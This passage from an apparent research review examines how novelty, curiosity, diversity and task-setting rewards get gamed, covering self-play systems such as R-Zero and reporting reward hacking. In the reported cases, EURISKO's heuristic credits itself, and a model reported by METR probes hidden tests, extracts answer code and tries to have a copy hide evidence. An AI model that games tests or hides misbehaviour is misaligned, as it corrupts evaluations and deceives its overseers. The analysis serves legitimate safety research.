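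The drawback of using a frozen model as a fixed standard is that nonsense keeps scoring as novel however often it appears, whereas curiosity rewards usually fade as the predictor learns. A correct answer with 100 meaningless tokens, 0.4% of its length, could have the highest novelty in its group. Maniparambil and colleagues report no such behaviour. The cap would limit the reward for such an answer, and the objective includes a small penalty for moving away from the same frozen model, which discourages what the bonus rewards.

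In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on logic puzzles and tested on 100 hard olympiad-style mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The model solved 23% of the problems before reinforcement learning, 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 36% after training with a diversity bonus. Single-attempt accuracy hardly differed between the two training methods, at 2.8% without the bonus and 3.2% with it.

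The bonus-trained model solved 16 problems that the other model missed, and missed nine that the other solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the seven-point gain could easily be chance. The comparison also uses only one training run per condition, and the reported result comes from the point in the bonus run that was best for mathematics. At that point, the model averaged about 57% on the training puzzles, compared with 64% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its pass@32 was about one point higher on AIME 2025 and two points lower on an easier set of olympiad-style problems.

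Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to a recovery of exploratory reasoning. They trained a classifier to label passages in the model's reasoning and found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced tentative hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the figures were 1.2 and 0.41. These counts are better evidence that the bonus changes how the model reasons than that the change helps it solve problems. The bonus-trained model produced 24 correct answers on the 16 problems that only it solved, and just three of those answers contained the patterns of hypothesis and backtracking that are supposed to explain its success.

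It is also unclear whether measuring surprise this way works better than rewarding randomness directly. Maniparambil and colleagues used smaller pilot runs to choose the number of tokens and the size of the bonus. In those runs, a plain bonus for randomness in token choice reached a pass@32 of 28%, the same as the frozen-model bonus. Results with the plain bonus peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while training with the frozen-model bonus stayed stable through step 20. The researchers ran only the frozen-model bonus at full scale.

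## Training tasks chosen because their outcome is uncertain

Some developers train one model, the solver, on tasks written by a second model, the setter (also called the challenger, proposer or questioner). The setter is trained too, often with a reward for tasks that the solver completes about half the time, because GRPO provides no learning signal on tasks that the solver always fails or always solves.

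For a task with success rate p, the two usual scores are

p(1 − p) and 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The first equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is highest at p = 1/2. The second falls linearly from 1 at p = 1/2 to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. Both depend only on the distance between p and 1/2, so they rank tasks in the same order.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use p(1 − p) to choose game levels for an agent. They call this score learnability and interpret it as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. They found that the scores then in use for navigation levels mostly failed to pick out levels that the agent solves only sometimes, so the agent spent much of its practice on levels it had already mastered. In their method, the agent plays thousands of randomly generated levels, and the program keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). The agent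 then trains on these and on new random levels, and the program repeats the selection at intervals. This beat the earlier methods in four environments. The method has no setter that could learn to exploit the score, and a layout of walls leaves little room for outcomes decided by chance.

### A task that stays at one half

Suppose a checker ignores the solver's answer and marks it correct at random with probability 1/2. The success rate stays at 1/2 however much the solver trains, so the setter can collect the maximum reward forever. A setter that writes arithmetic problems has to keep making them harder as the solver improves to earn the same reward.

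The law of total variance shows why the score can't separate the two cases. Let R be the reward for an attempt, 1 or 0, and Y the solver's answer. Then

p(1 − p) = Var(R) = Var(E[R | Y]) + E[Var(R | Y)].

The first term measures how much the expected reward differs between answers, which is what training can use. The second is randomness that remains once the answer is known, the counterpart of irreducible error in curiosity rewards. For an arithmetic problem that the solver gets right half the time, the terms are 1/4 and 0. For the coin flip, they are 0 and 1/4. (If the checker tosses the coin once and stores the result, the solver can memorise it, but that doesn't help with the next toss.)

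*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes this argument for a system in which one role, the setter, plants bugs in software and another, the solver, repairs them. A setter that controls the tests can write one that fails at random. Requiring the test to give the same result every time doesn't solve the problem, because the test can compute a pseudorandom number from the text of the solver's code. If the tests are off limits, the setter can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the code until the solver can't find it. The paper calls this behaviour theoretical and adds that even a very capable setter might not find the strategy without information about the game it is playing.

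The same paper describes a "tunnel-vision" setter, which needs no randomness. It picks one kind of task with adjustable difficulty, such as multiplying long numbers, and adds digits as the solver improves. The success rate stays on target while the solver practises only multiplication.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start from one language model and use no outside questions or answers. Two copies of the model become the setter and the solver, and each round has four steps:

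1. The setter writes mathematics questions. The solver, whose weights are frozen for now, answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct.
2. The setter earns 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|, where p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the batch.
3. The updated setter writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
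4. The solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority.

This p̂ measures agreement, not accuracy. If a question has two equally plausible readings and the solver picks one at random each time, its ten answers are distributed like ten coin tosses. The setter's reward then averages about 0.75 out of 1, and the question passes the filter 89% of the time. A sound question that the solver has a 90% chance of answering correctly passes only 7% of the time.

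A vague question doesn't stay at one half under this scheme, because the solver is rewarded for whichever reading won the vote and can learn to repeat it. The question then stops earning the setter a reward, but the solver has learned an arbitrary answer, and the setter can write another vague question. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that a solver rewarded for self-consistency converges on answers that agree with one another whether or not they are correct.

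Huang and colleagues used two outside models to check the majority answers. GPT-4o checked the answers to 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and Gemini checked a separate sample over four rounds. The last column gives the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Round | Majority answers correct (GPT-4o) | Majority answers correct (Gemini) | Solver's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
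| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The solver started at about 42.6, so the early rounds helped a great deal even with many wrong labels. Scored against GPT-4o's answers, the solver got 51.5% of the second round's questions right and 50.5% of the third's. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward works as designed. They also conclude that the questions got harder, since the first-round solver's accuracy fell from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third. But they treated GPT-4o as always right, so questions with no right answer would also look harder.

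They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model in the table was still improving at 48.8%. This rules out a single label-accuracy threshold for all models, but a small model may tolerate fewer errors.

Newer systems, including *Learning What to Practice* (2026), still use this reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) also builds on R-Zero but argues that the reward measures only the solver's uncertainty.

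### Measuring the faulty questions

The majority answer can be wrong because the question is hard or because it is faulty. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had faults such as ambiguous definitions, missing conditions or contradictory assumptions.

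Huang and colleagues expected the agreement filter to remove ambiguous questions, but in the fifth round it did the opposite, and only 27.64% of the questions it kept were valid. That figure is consistent with 34 valid questions out of 123 kept, in which case 45 of the 77 it rejected were valid. The filter still helps somewhat, since R-Zero's mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 without it. It removes questions that are too easy, and perhaps those so confused that hardly any two answers match.

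The drift was observed, but its cause is less certain. Although the coin-toss calculation shows that the reward favours vague questions, a small model trying to write harder problems would probably make more mistakes under any reward.

Li and colleagues tested whether faulty questions do harm by training the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were faulty in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. Training on the faulty set barely raised the model's score, from 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91. But the repaired set also had 66% more valid questions. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would show how much of the difference comes from the faulty questions doing harm and how much from having fewer valid questions to learn from.

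They also found that the questions were concentrated in a few types, with three making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round's filtered questions. R-Zero groups similarly worded questions into clusters and penalizes larger clusters more, but it had split the largest type into 22 clusters. A type that fills 30% of a batch would receive a penalty of 0.30 as one cluster, but only about 0.014 if it were split evenly into 22.

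Their fix, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "invalid" to faulty questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. If more than half of the solver's replies to a question are "invalid", the setter gets a negative reward. Otherwise it gets the usual reward for uncertainty, but only if a frozen copy of the base model finds no question of the same type among eight others from the batch. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this check about 43% of the time, compared with about 6% for a type that makes up 30%.

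After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model and R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest makes no further calls to the stronger model once the rounds begin, but it depends on that model's initial labels. The setter could also learn to write faulty questions that the solver fails to recognise, though the scores did not collapse over ten rounds of training.

### Tasks checked by running code

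*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the majority vote with running code. One model acts as both setter and solver. The setter writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct a program from examples.

The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore gets a higher reward (0.875) than one solved four times (0.5), although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the most. With n attempts at a true success rate p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 8 this peaks at p ≈ 0.26, so a degenerate task whose outcome is pure chance would maximize the setter's expected reward if the solver succeeded about 26% of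 the time.

It isn't clear that one half is the best target either. Huang and colleagues justify it with a lower bound, p(1 − p)/(2β²), on the KL divergence between the current solver and an ideal one. Most such training uses a penalised objective. If the ideal solver is the solution of that objective, with the current solver as the starting model, the divergence is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At p = 1/2 this is smaller than the supposed bound, and with β = 0.1 it is largest near p = 0.1. The peak approaches one half only when β is large. The experimental evidence still favours the middle. *SPICE* (2025) compared four rewards for the setter, including those of R-Zero and Absolute Zero, and the one based on the variance of success did best.

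Running the code prevents the errors that a majority vote makes, but it can still admit tasks whose answers the solver can only guess. To keep out random programs, Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. By itself, this check would pass half of all programs that return a fair coin toss. More runs would catch nearly all of them, but would never catch a deterministic program that prints one cell of the cellular automaton rule 30 after many steps. A solver that can't carry out those steps would have to guess, and would be right about half the time.

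Zhao and colleagues report large gains rather than a collapse into such puzzles. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model improved by 5.0 points on programming benchmarks and 15.2 on mathematics. But *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that over nine rounds of similar training, rewards rose gradually while the tasks' epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure, was unstable. This shows that the reward is a poor guide to the tasks' learnable structure, but not that the setter had learned to pose tasks with random outcomes.

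### Filters, disagreement and measured improvement

Other systems tie questions to outside material. In *WIST* (2026), the setter reads a web document and writes a question with its answer, and the solver has to answer without the document. The setter still gets the most reward at p = 1/2, but is penalized for questions that fail a validity check.

*Survive or Collapse* reports that whether training collapses depends mainly on the filter that decides which tasks enter training. It also reports that, when the solver's reward is self-consistency, training collapses faster if the setter has access to verified answers than if it does not. Giving only the setter a reliable check is therefore not enough to prevent collapse.

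*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) uses disagreement between models instead of an outside check, adding a bonus to R-Zero's reward when three solvers reach different majority answers. Two are the same model sampled at different levels of randomness, and the third is a Llama model. Average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics rose by 1.34 points, though this version also had one more round of setter training than the baseline.

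Vague questions make models disagree just as hard ones do. The reported means and standard deviations imply that, if no solver timed out, all three gave different answers to about 31% of the questions in the first batch and 42% in the eighth. Selvendran and Zhang didn't measure how many of these questions were valid, and they leave open whether the method avoids collapse over several rounds.

The most direct alternative is to reward the setter for the solver's measured improvement, as learning-progress rewards do for a curious agent. Training the solver separately on every candidate task would take a lot of compute, so *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example would move the solver's weights. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient on verified solutions to its task and the gradient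 on reference solutions. In the coding version, the references come from a fixed outside set of problems that the setter never sees in its prompts. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' size, which can grow without their directions aligning any better.

Based on the formula, a coin flip should earn almost nothing under this reward, because its gradient has no consistent relation to the reference gradient. The reward also makes the outside problems the standard for what is worth learning, so a setter would earn little for a useful task unrelated to them.

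## What the artificial-life and AI-training cases share, and where they differ

In the table, "observed" means a search or training run maximised the score and produced the degenerate solution. "Ranked" means researchers scored existing candidates and found degenerate ones at or near the top. "Predicted" means the result follows from how the score works, but nobody has reported it.

| Case | Proxy score | Degenerate solution | Evidence | Repair | What can satisfy the repaired score |
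| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cellular automata | Compressed length | Chaotic rules | Ranked | Compress two moments jointly | Rules that copy or shift their input (ranked) |
| Evolving populations | Number of different variants | Mutations that don't help their carriers | Ranked | Count only lineages that persist | Lucky lineages; memorising an endless random list (predicted) |
| Curiosity | Prediction error | Watching a noisy television | Observed | Reward the fall in error | Memorising fixed random patterns (predicted) |
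| Carle's Game | Distance the centre of mass moves | Waves, resets and a chaotic boundary | Observed | Let people judge | None reported, but people can watch only a few runs |
| Images of simulated worlds | Difference between pixels | Fresh noise | Predicted | Compare CLIP vectors | Images with different vectors but no meaningful difference (predicted) |
| Diversity bonus | Distance between answers' embeddings | A correct answer followed by unrelated text | Observed | Require similarity to the prompt | Related but useless text (observed) |
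| Task setting | Closeness of the success rate to one half | Coin flips and vague questions | Coin flips predicted; rise in faulty questions observed | Penalise questions that the solver calls invalid | Faulty questions that the solver doesn't recognise (predicted) |

Only the curiosity, Carle's Game and diversity-bonus cases provide clear evidence that optimisation produced the degenerate solution. In the task-setting case, the share of faulty questions rose during training, but the reward may not have caused this.

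### What the scores leave out

All seven scores measure some kind of difference or surprise. They don't measure whether the difference can be learned, whether it lasts or whether it matters, so fresh noise scores well even though it has none of these properties.

Most repairs add one missing property. Joint compression favours patterns that last, learning progress favours what can be learned, and a persistence filter favours variants that help their carriers. Each still lets some trivial output through, because none measures whether a difference matters. Designers rely on people to judge that, or on models trained on human writing and photographs.

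Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis as a general explanation for failures of this kind in language models. A score reduces many features of an output to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever of them is easiest to produce. In open-ended search, a glider and a small patch of random cells can have exactly the same description length, and a sound arithmetic problem can have exactly the same success rate as a coin flip.

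Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward. In open-ended search, nobody can calculate this gap because nobody can write down the true objective. The closest substitute for that objective in the seven cases is the set of 500 cellular automata that five people labelled as interesting or not.

### Where the cases differ

A search can return disorder simply because disorder is common. More than 99% of three-state rules drawn in the simplest way are completely disordered, so picking rules blindly, without any score, would almost always produce disorder. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish too, but a trained language model rarely writes them, so it takes more optimisation to make the model produce gibberish.

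Suppose one candidate in a million is degenerate and outscores every normal candidate. The best of 1,000 random candidates is then degenerate about 0.1% of the time, but the best of ten million is degenerate more than 99.99% of the time. Training can reach a degenerate output with far fewer samples because it doesn't need to find the whole exploit at once. If one irrelevant sentence slightly increases an answer's diversity bonus, training makes such sentences more likely, and longer digressions can follow. Changing how candidates are sampled helps when disorder is common, as it was for the three-state rules, but helps much less when training can move towards disorder step by step.

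The cases also differ in whether the thing being scored can act. A cellular automaton rule runs the same way whether or not anyone measures it. An agent with a remote control can produce a new picture at any time, and an agent in Carle's Game can clear the grid when a reset earns the most reward. A task setter has even more control, since it writes the task that determines its reward. In R-Zero, the solver's own answers also determine which answer counts as correct.

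Mathematics problems have correct answers, so a designer can withhold the diversity bonus from wrong ones. Artificial life has no such standard for judging a cellular automaton. The nearest equivalent is a minimal criterion, which the designer has to invent and set at the right strictness. Even a perfect check can't prevent gaming that it doesn't test for, such as the padding in correct answers to grade-school problems.

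Finally, the cases differ in whether pursuing noise means losing some other reward. When novelty is the only reward, there is no other reward to lose. In the maze with the television, time spent switching channels delays the reward of 1 at the goal. But if the channels give a curiosity reward of 0.01 per step, an agent gets as much from 100 steps of television as from reaching the goal (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Under the diversity bonus, a wrong answer usually loses more than it gains by being unusual, but extra text after a correct answer loses nothing. A task reward therefore leaves an incentive to be trivially different, but favours differences that don't reduce the task reward.

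### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure M can fail to achieve a goal G. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with height and basketball:

- Regressional: choosing a high M also selects for the error in M. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably not be as good as the best player, who is shorter.
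- Extremal: the usual relation between M and G breaks down at extreme values of M. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises M in a way that doesn't raise G. Basketball skill goes with height, but practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

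The regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart failure need only selection, while the causal kind needs someone to intervene. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a causal failure disappears if one samples cases where the measure is high instead of acting to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial kind includes "cobra effects", in which an incentive gives an agent a reason to raise the measure. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

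| Case | Closest kind | Where the fit is poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cellular automata | Extremal | Disorder is the usual result of a random rule, not a rare extreme |
| Evolving populations | Regressional | Researchers mostly measured novelty without selecting for it |
| Curiosity | Causal | An agent without a remote control can still go and watch a television |
| Carle's Game | Causal | The reward gave the agent its goal, so this is also a cobra effect |
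| Images of simulated worlds | Extremal | Nobody has reported the score for pure noise |
| Diversity bonus | Causal | Training also selects among answers that the model has already written |
| Task setting | Adversarial | Faulty questions may be mistakes and not a response to the reward |

For cellular automata, the kind of failure matters because each kind has its own standard remedy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of extremal failure in which the relationship between the metric M and the goal G changes past a threshold. Compressed length behaves this way, rising from the dull rules to the ones with gliders and then to chaos. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing a high value of M, but not so high that it leaves the familiar region. For compressed length, that means aiming for a middle value, which failed earlier.

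When a failure is purely regressional, the advice is to keep choosing the highest M, which overestimates G but is still the best choice available. That may be acceptable when a few lineages pass a persistence filter by luck, but applied to compressed length it would select only chaos. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A novelty search that has solved a maze and keeps collecting slightly different stopping points resembles the weak form. Compressed length resembles the strong form, because raising the threshold removes the gliders before it removes the noise.

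The adversarial category fits the seven cases least well. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category is too broad to be very useful, and the cases support this. If every incentive can create a cobra effect, the category includes any agent trained on a proxy, even one that merely learned to stay near a television. None of the seven cases shows an agent that distinguishes the score from the task and deliberately manipulates the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) didn't expect adversarial failures in its own experiments because the models weren't powerful enough, but warned that later models might be powerful enough.

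### Noise and tampering

A system doesn't have to be powerful to tamper with its own score. EURISKO was a program that tried to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from mathematics to circuit design. It gave each heuristic a number called its Worth. Lenat, the program's author, recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible Worth, 999. He couldn't at first see why. H59 had earned its rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

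This problem differs from noise because the conjectures may well have deserved their ratings, but the record of who had found them was false. A better measure of interestingness would not have removed H59's advantage, because H59 would just have taken credit for better conjectures.

Lenat fixed the problem by putting a small part of the program's code where the heuristics couldn't change it. Ordinary safeguards wouldn't have worked, because the heuristics could have changed those too. But protecting the code doesn't stop noise from scoring well, because noise earns its score even when the program calculates everything correctly. A designer therefore needs a measure that doesn't reward noise, as well as scoring code that the search can't edit.

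EURISKO also found loopholes that involved neither noise nor tampering. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval war game tournament. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101, so the first hit still left enough crew, at 100.

Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, and the organisers changed the rules. Lenat saw nothing wrong with the loopholes, because the aim was to win, not to learn about real naval warfare. The same designs undermined the tournament for organisers who wanted realistic fleets. The three exploits in Carle's Game are closer to these loopholes than to H59, since the agents used only actions the game allowed.

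### Reward hacking in 2026

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking in language models into four levels, according to what the model exploits:

- At the feature level, it exaggerates surface traits that raise the score, such as length or flattery.
- At the representation level, it takes a shortcut to an acceptable answer, for example by making up the reasoning.
- At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of the model that judges it.
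- At the environment level, it changes the tests, logs or tools used to check its work.

Padding an answer with unrelated text belongs mainly to the feature level, and planting a random test, as a setter might, to the environment level. Wang and colleagues write that models move up these levels as they become more capable. H59 is a counterexample because it was a simple rule that altered the records used to evaluate it, so what a system can tamper with depends on its access as well as its ability.

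In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on small grid puzzles with a reward the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a task about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, without any training on the task. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

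Some of the untrained models' failures may not be reward hacking, because the prompts didn't explain the goals or the rewards. In a boat-racing task, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off one arrow, which Çağatan and Zhao call an exploit. But it earned a visible reward of only 9.43, compared with 24.07 for a model that completed laps, so it may just have played badly.

In the most capable models, cheating can make an evaluation nearly impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In one task, the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected rate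 of cheating on METR's standard test setup was the highest of any public model up to then.

| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is too strict if the model could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and adds that the rate of cheating can also depend on the prompts and task wording.

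METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported such behaviour, but warns that if later models misbehave less visibly, they may only have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.) Noise in a cellular automaton doesn't raise this worry. A person can usually recognise it at once by looking at the grid, but there are too many grids for people to check them all.

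### Does open-ended search leave less to exploit?

Davis suggests that a more open-ended approach can, in principle, leave less of a reward function to exploit. For example, a search that doesn't reward forward travel gives no advantage to a tall body that falls over. The enclosed maze experiment partly supports this view, since novelty search solved the maze far more often than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

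Replacing a task reward with a novelty score removes the task reward's loopholes but introduces others, because the search still needs some way to choose what to keep, and that too can be exploited. Novelty search, for example, lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze.

More exploration might still help agents that settle too early on a bad strategy. Çağatan and Zhao say their trained models failed for this reason, finding a locally rewarding strategy before a safer one. Prompts to explore and a bonus for randomness didn't fix the problem, though neither is the same as novelty search.

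Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search may be harder to make safe than search for a fixed goal. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm, from the explicit incentives that drive the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives. The explicit incentive in an ordinary search for an accurate classifier directly translates the objective, whereas in open-ended search it is often only a guess about what will eventually lead to the objective. For example, biological evolution produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, without directly rewarding intelligence.

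This indirectness makes a faulty novelty score harder to notice than a faulty accuracy score, because designers never intended a novelty score to closely resemble the final result.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that produced them. People use birth control and devote themselves to art and justice, and much of what they value comes from not simply maximising reproduction. However, people who approve of their own departure from evolution's incentives would not necessarily approve of what artificial agents came to want. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that safety may depend on whether such agents would share human values or respect human interests.

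They offer few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how far the results diverge. If they diverge widely, a designer can't predict much from the starting conditions. Another is a benchmark in which novelty search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. An ordinary novelty score rewards a crash in a new place like any other new behaviour. In a simulation, the search can discard that candidate afterwards, but a real robot would already be damaged.

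## How to build and test a novelty score

Several definitions of complexity and open-endedness give noise a low value by design, because they count only an output's structure and not its random part. All are hard or impossible to compute exactly, so a working score can only approximate them. They still help a designer decide what to measure and see which dull outputs would score well even if the measurement were perfect.

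### Definitions that give noise a low value

Sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988, builds on Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. One can describe an output x by first describing a set S that contains it and then saying which member of S it is. The second part holds the randomness, so sophistication counts only the first. In the version that Finzi and colleagues give, it is

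nsoph_c(x) = min { K(S) : K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c }.

The condition requires x to be a typical member of S, one that no description can pick out with a saving of c or more bits. For a blank 64 by 64 grid, S can contain just that grid, and for fresh noise, S can be the set of all possible grids. Both sets have short descriptions, so both grids have low sophistication.

However, anything that a short program generates also has low sophistication. A full run of a Life-like rule from a random starting grid is a typical member of the set of all such runs, and describing that set takes only 18 bits for the rule, a few for the number of steps, and a short simulator. Conway's Game of Life therefore scores no higher than the chaotic rule Seeds. Strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can identify one with certainty. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit L such that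 the system cannot prove that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L. The same limit applies to sophistication, up to a constant. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, also from 1988, measures time instead of length. It is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce the output. A blank grid is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Noise is shallow too, because its shortest program contains a copy of the noise and just prints it. Deep outputs take a long calculation to produce from a short description.

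Deterministic chaos can also be deep. The grid made from every 48th row of rule 30 has a short program, but that program has to update a ring of 64 cells 3,024 times. That is about 194,000 cell updates for 4,096 cells of output. Unless a shortcut exists, this grid is much deeper than fresh noise that looks the same. Logical depth can't be computed in general because it depends on the shortest program. Cisneros and colleagues mention work that approximated it by the time needed to decompress an image.

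Hughes and colleagues base their definition on an observer who learns, instead of on the shortest program. Given any fixed history, there must always be a later output that is harder to predict (novelty), and a longer history must always make outputs easier to predict (learnability). White noise fails, and so does a blank screen, because its prediction error is always zero. They also consider a television that someone keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may bring novelty, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

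A random walk meets both conditions. Suppose the output is one number that goes up or down by 1 at each step, depending on a coin toss. The best prediction of any later value is the current value, so an observer who has seen t values predicts value T with an expected squared error of T − t. This error grows without limit as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so the random walk counts as open-ended for an observer who uses squared error. The definition is also laborious to check. A run of only 100 outputs has 4,950 pairs of t and T, and a finite run can't show what happens later.

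Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novel and learnable output need not help an agent do anything better. They study bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on an unknown θ. Their measure, the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ, is

B_ρ = inf { I(θ; A) : expected reward of A ≥ ρ },

the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose an action A with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. Suppose there are ten slot machines, each with a fixed payout somewhere between 0 and 1. One pull reveals a real number exactly, which is an infinite amount of information, but naming the best machine never takes more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. This environment is therefore not open-ended, however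 much the agent finds out.

The measure excludes useless information, such as the details of noise, but it requires a reward, which a search without a goal doesn't have. It also counts a dull system as open-ended. In Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment, θ is an endless list of independent random numbers, and the agent's reward is the sum of the entries it selects. The agent improves forever by learning which entries are positive, much like the organisms that memorise an endless list of coin tosses.

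### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Let T now be a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of this best program is the epiplexity. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

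For noise, the best program is a short one that gives every outcome the same probability, so epiplexity is low and entropy is high. For a blank or alternating pattern, both are low. Pseudorandom output also counts as noise if the observer's computing time is limited. Sophistication and logical depth don't treat such output as random, because they allow unlimited computation.

Finzi and colleagues also measured epiplexity for three elementary cellular automata. The periodic rule 15 had low epiplexity and low entropy, the chaotic rule 30 had low epiplexity and maximal entropy, and the class 4 rule 54 had high epiplexity and medium entropy. This is close to testing the measure on control inputs for order, disorder and structure.

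Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. The simpler estimate is the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. On binary noise the loss stays at 1 bit per cell, so the area is zero. If the loss falls from 1 to 0 within the first 1,000 cells, the area is at most 1,000 bits. If it falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over a million cells, the area is 250,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic. A more rigorous one, which trains a second network to imitate the first, typically takes two to ten times as long. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), training by gradient descent requires a signal for each batch that takes little compute, and neither estimate naturally gives one.

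Epiplexity counts memorised random data as structure. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, 450 cells each show a fixed random pattern of 200 bits. For an observer who sees each pattern many times, the shortest way to encode the data is to store every pattern, which takes 90,000 bits, so the epiplexity is at least about that high. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever its content, and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

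| Definition | Blank grid | Fresh noise | A run of the Game of Life | Dull output with a high value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low | Nobody can point to a certain example of any high value |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | High, if no shortcut exists | Rule 30 after many steps |
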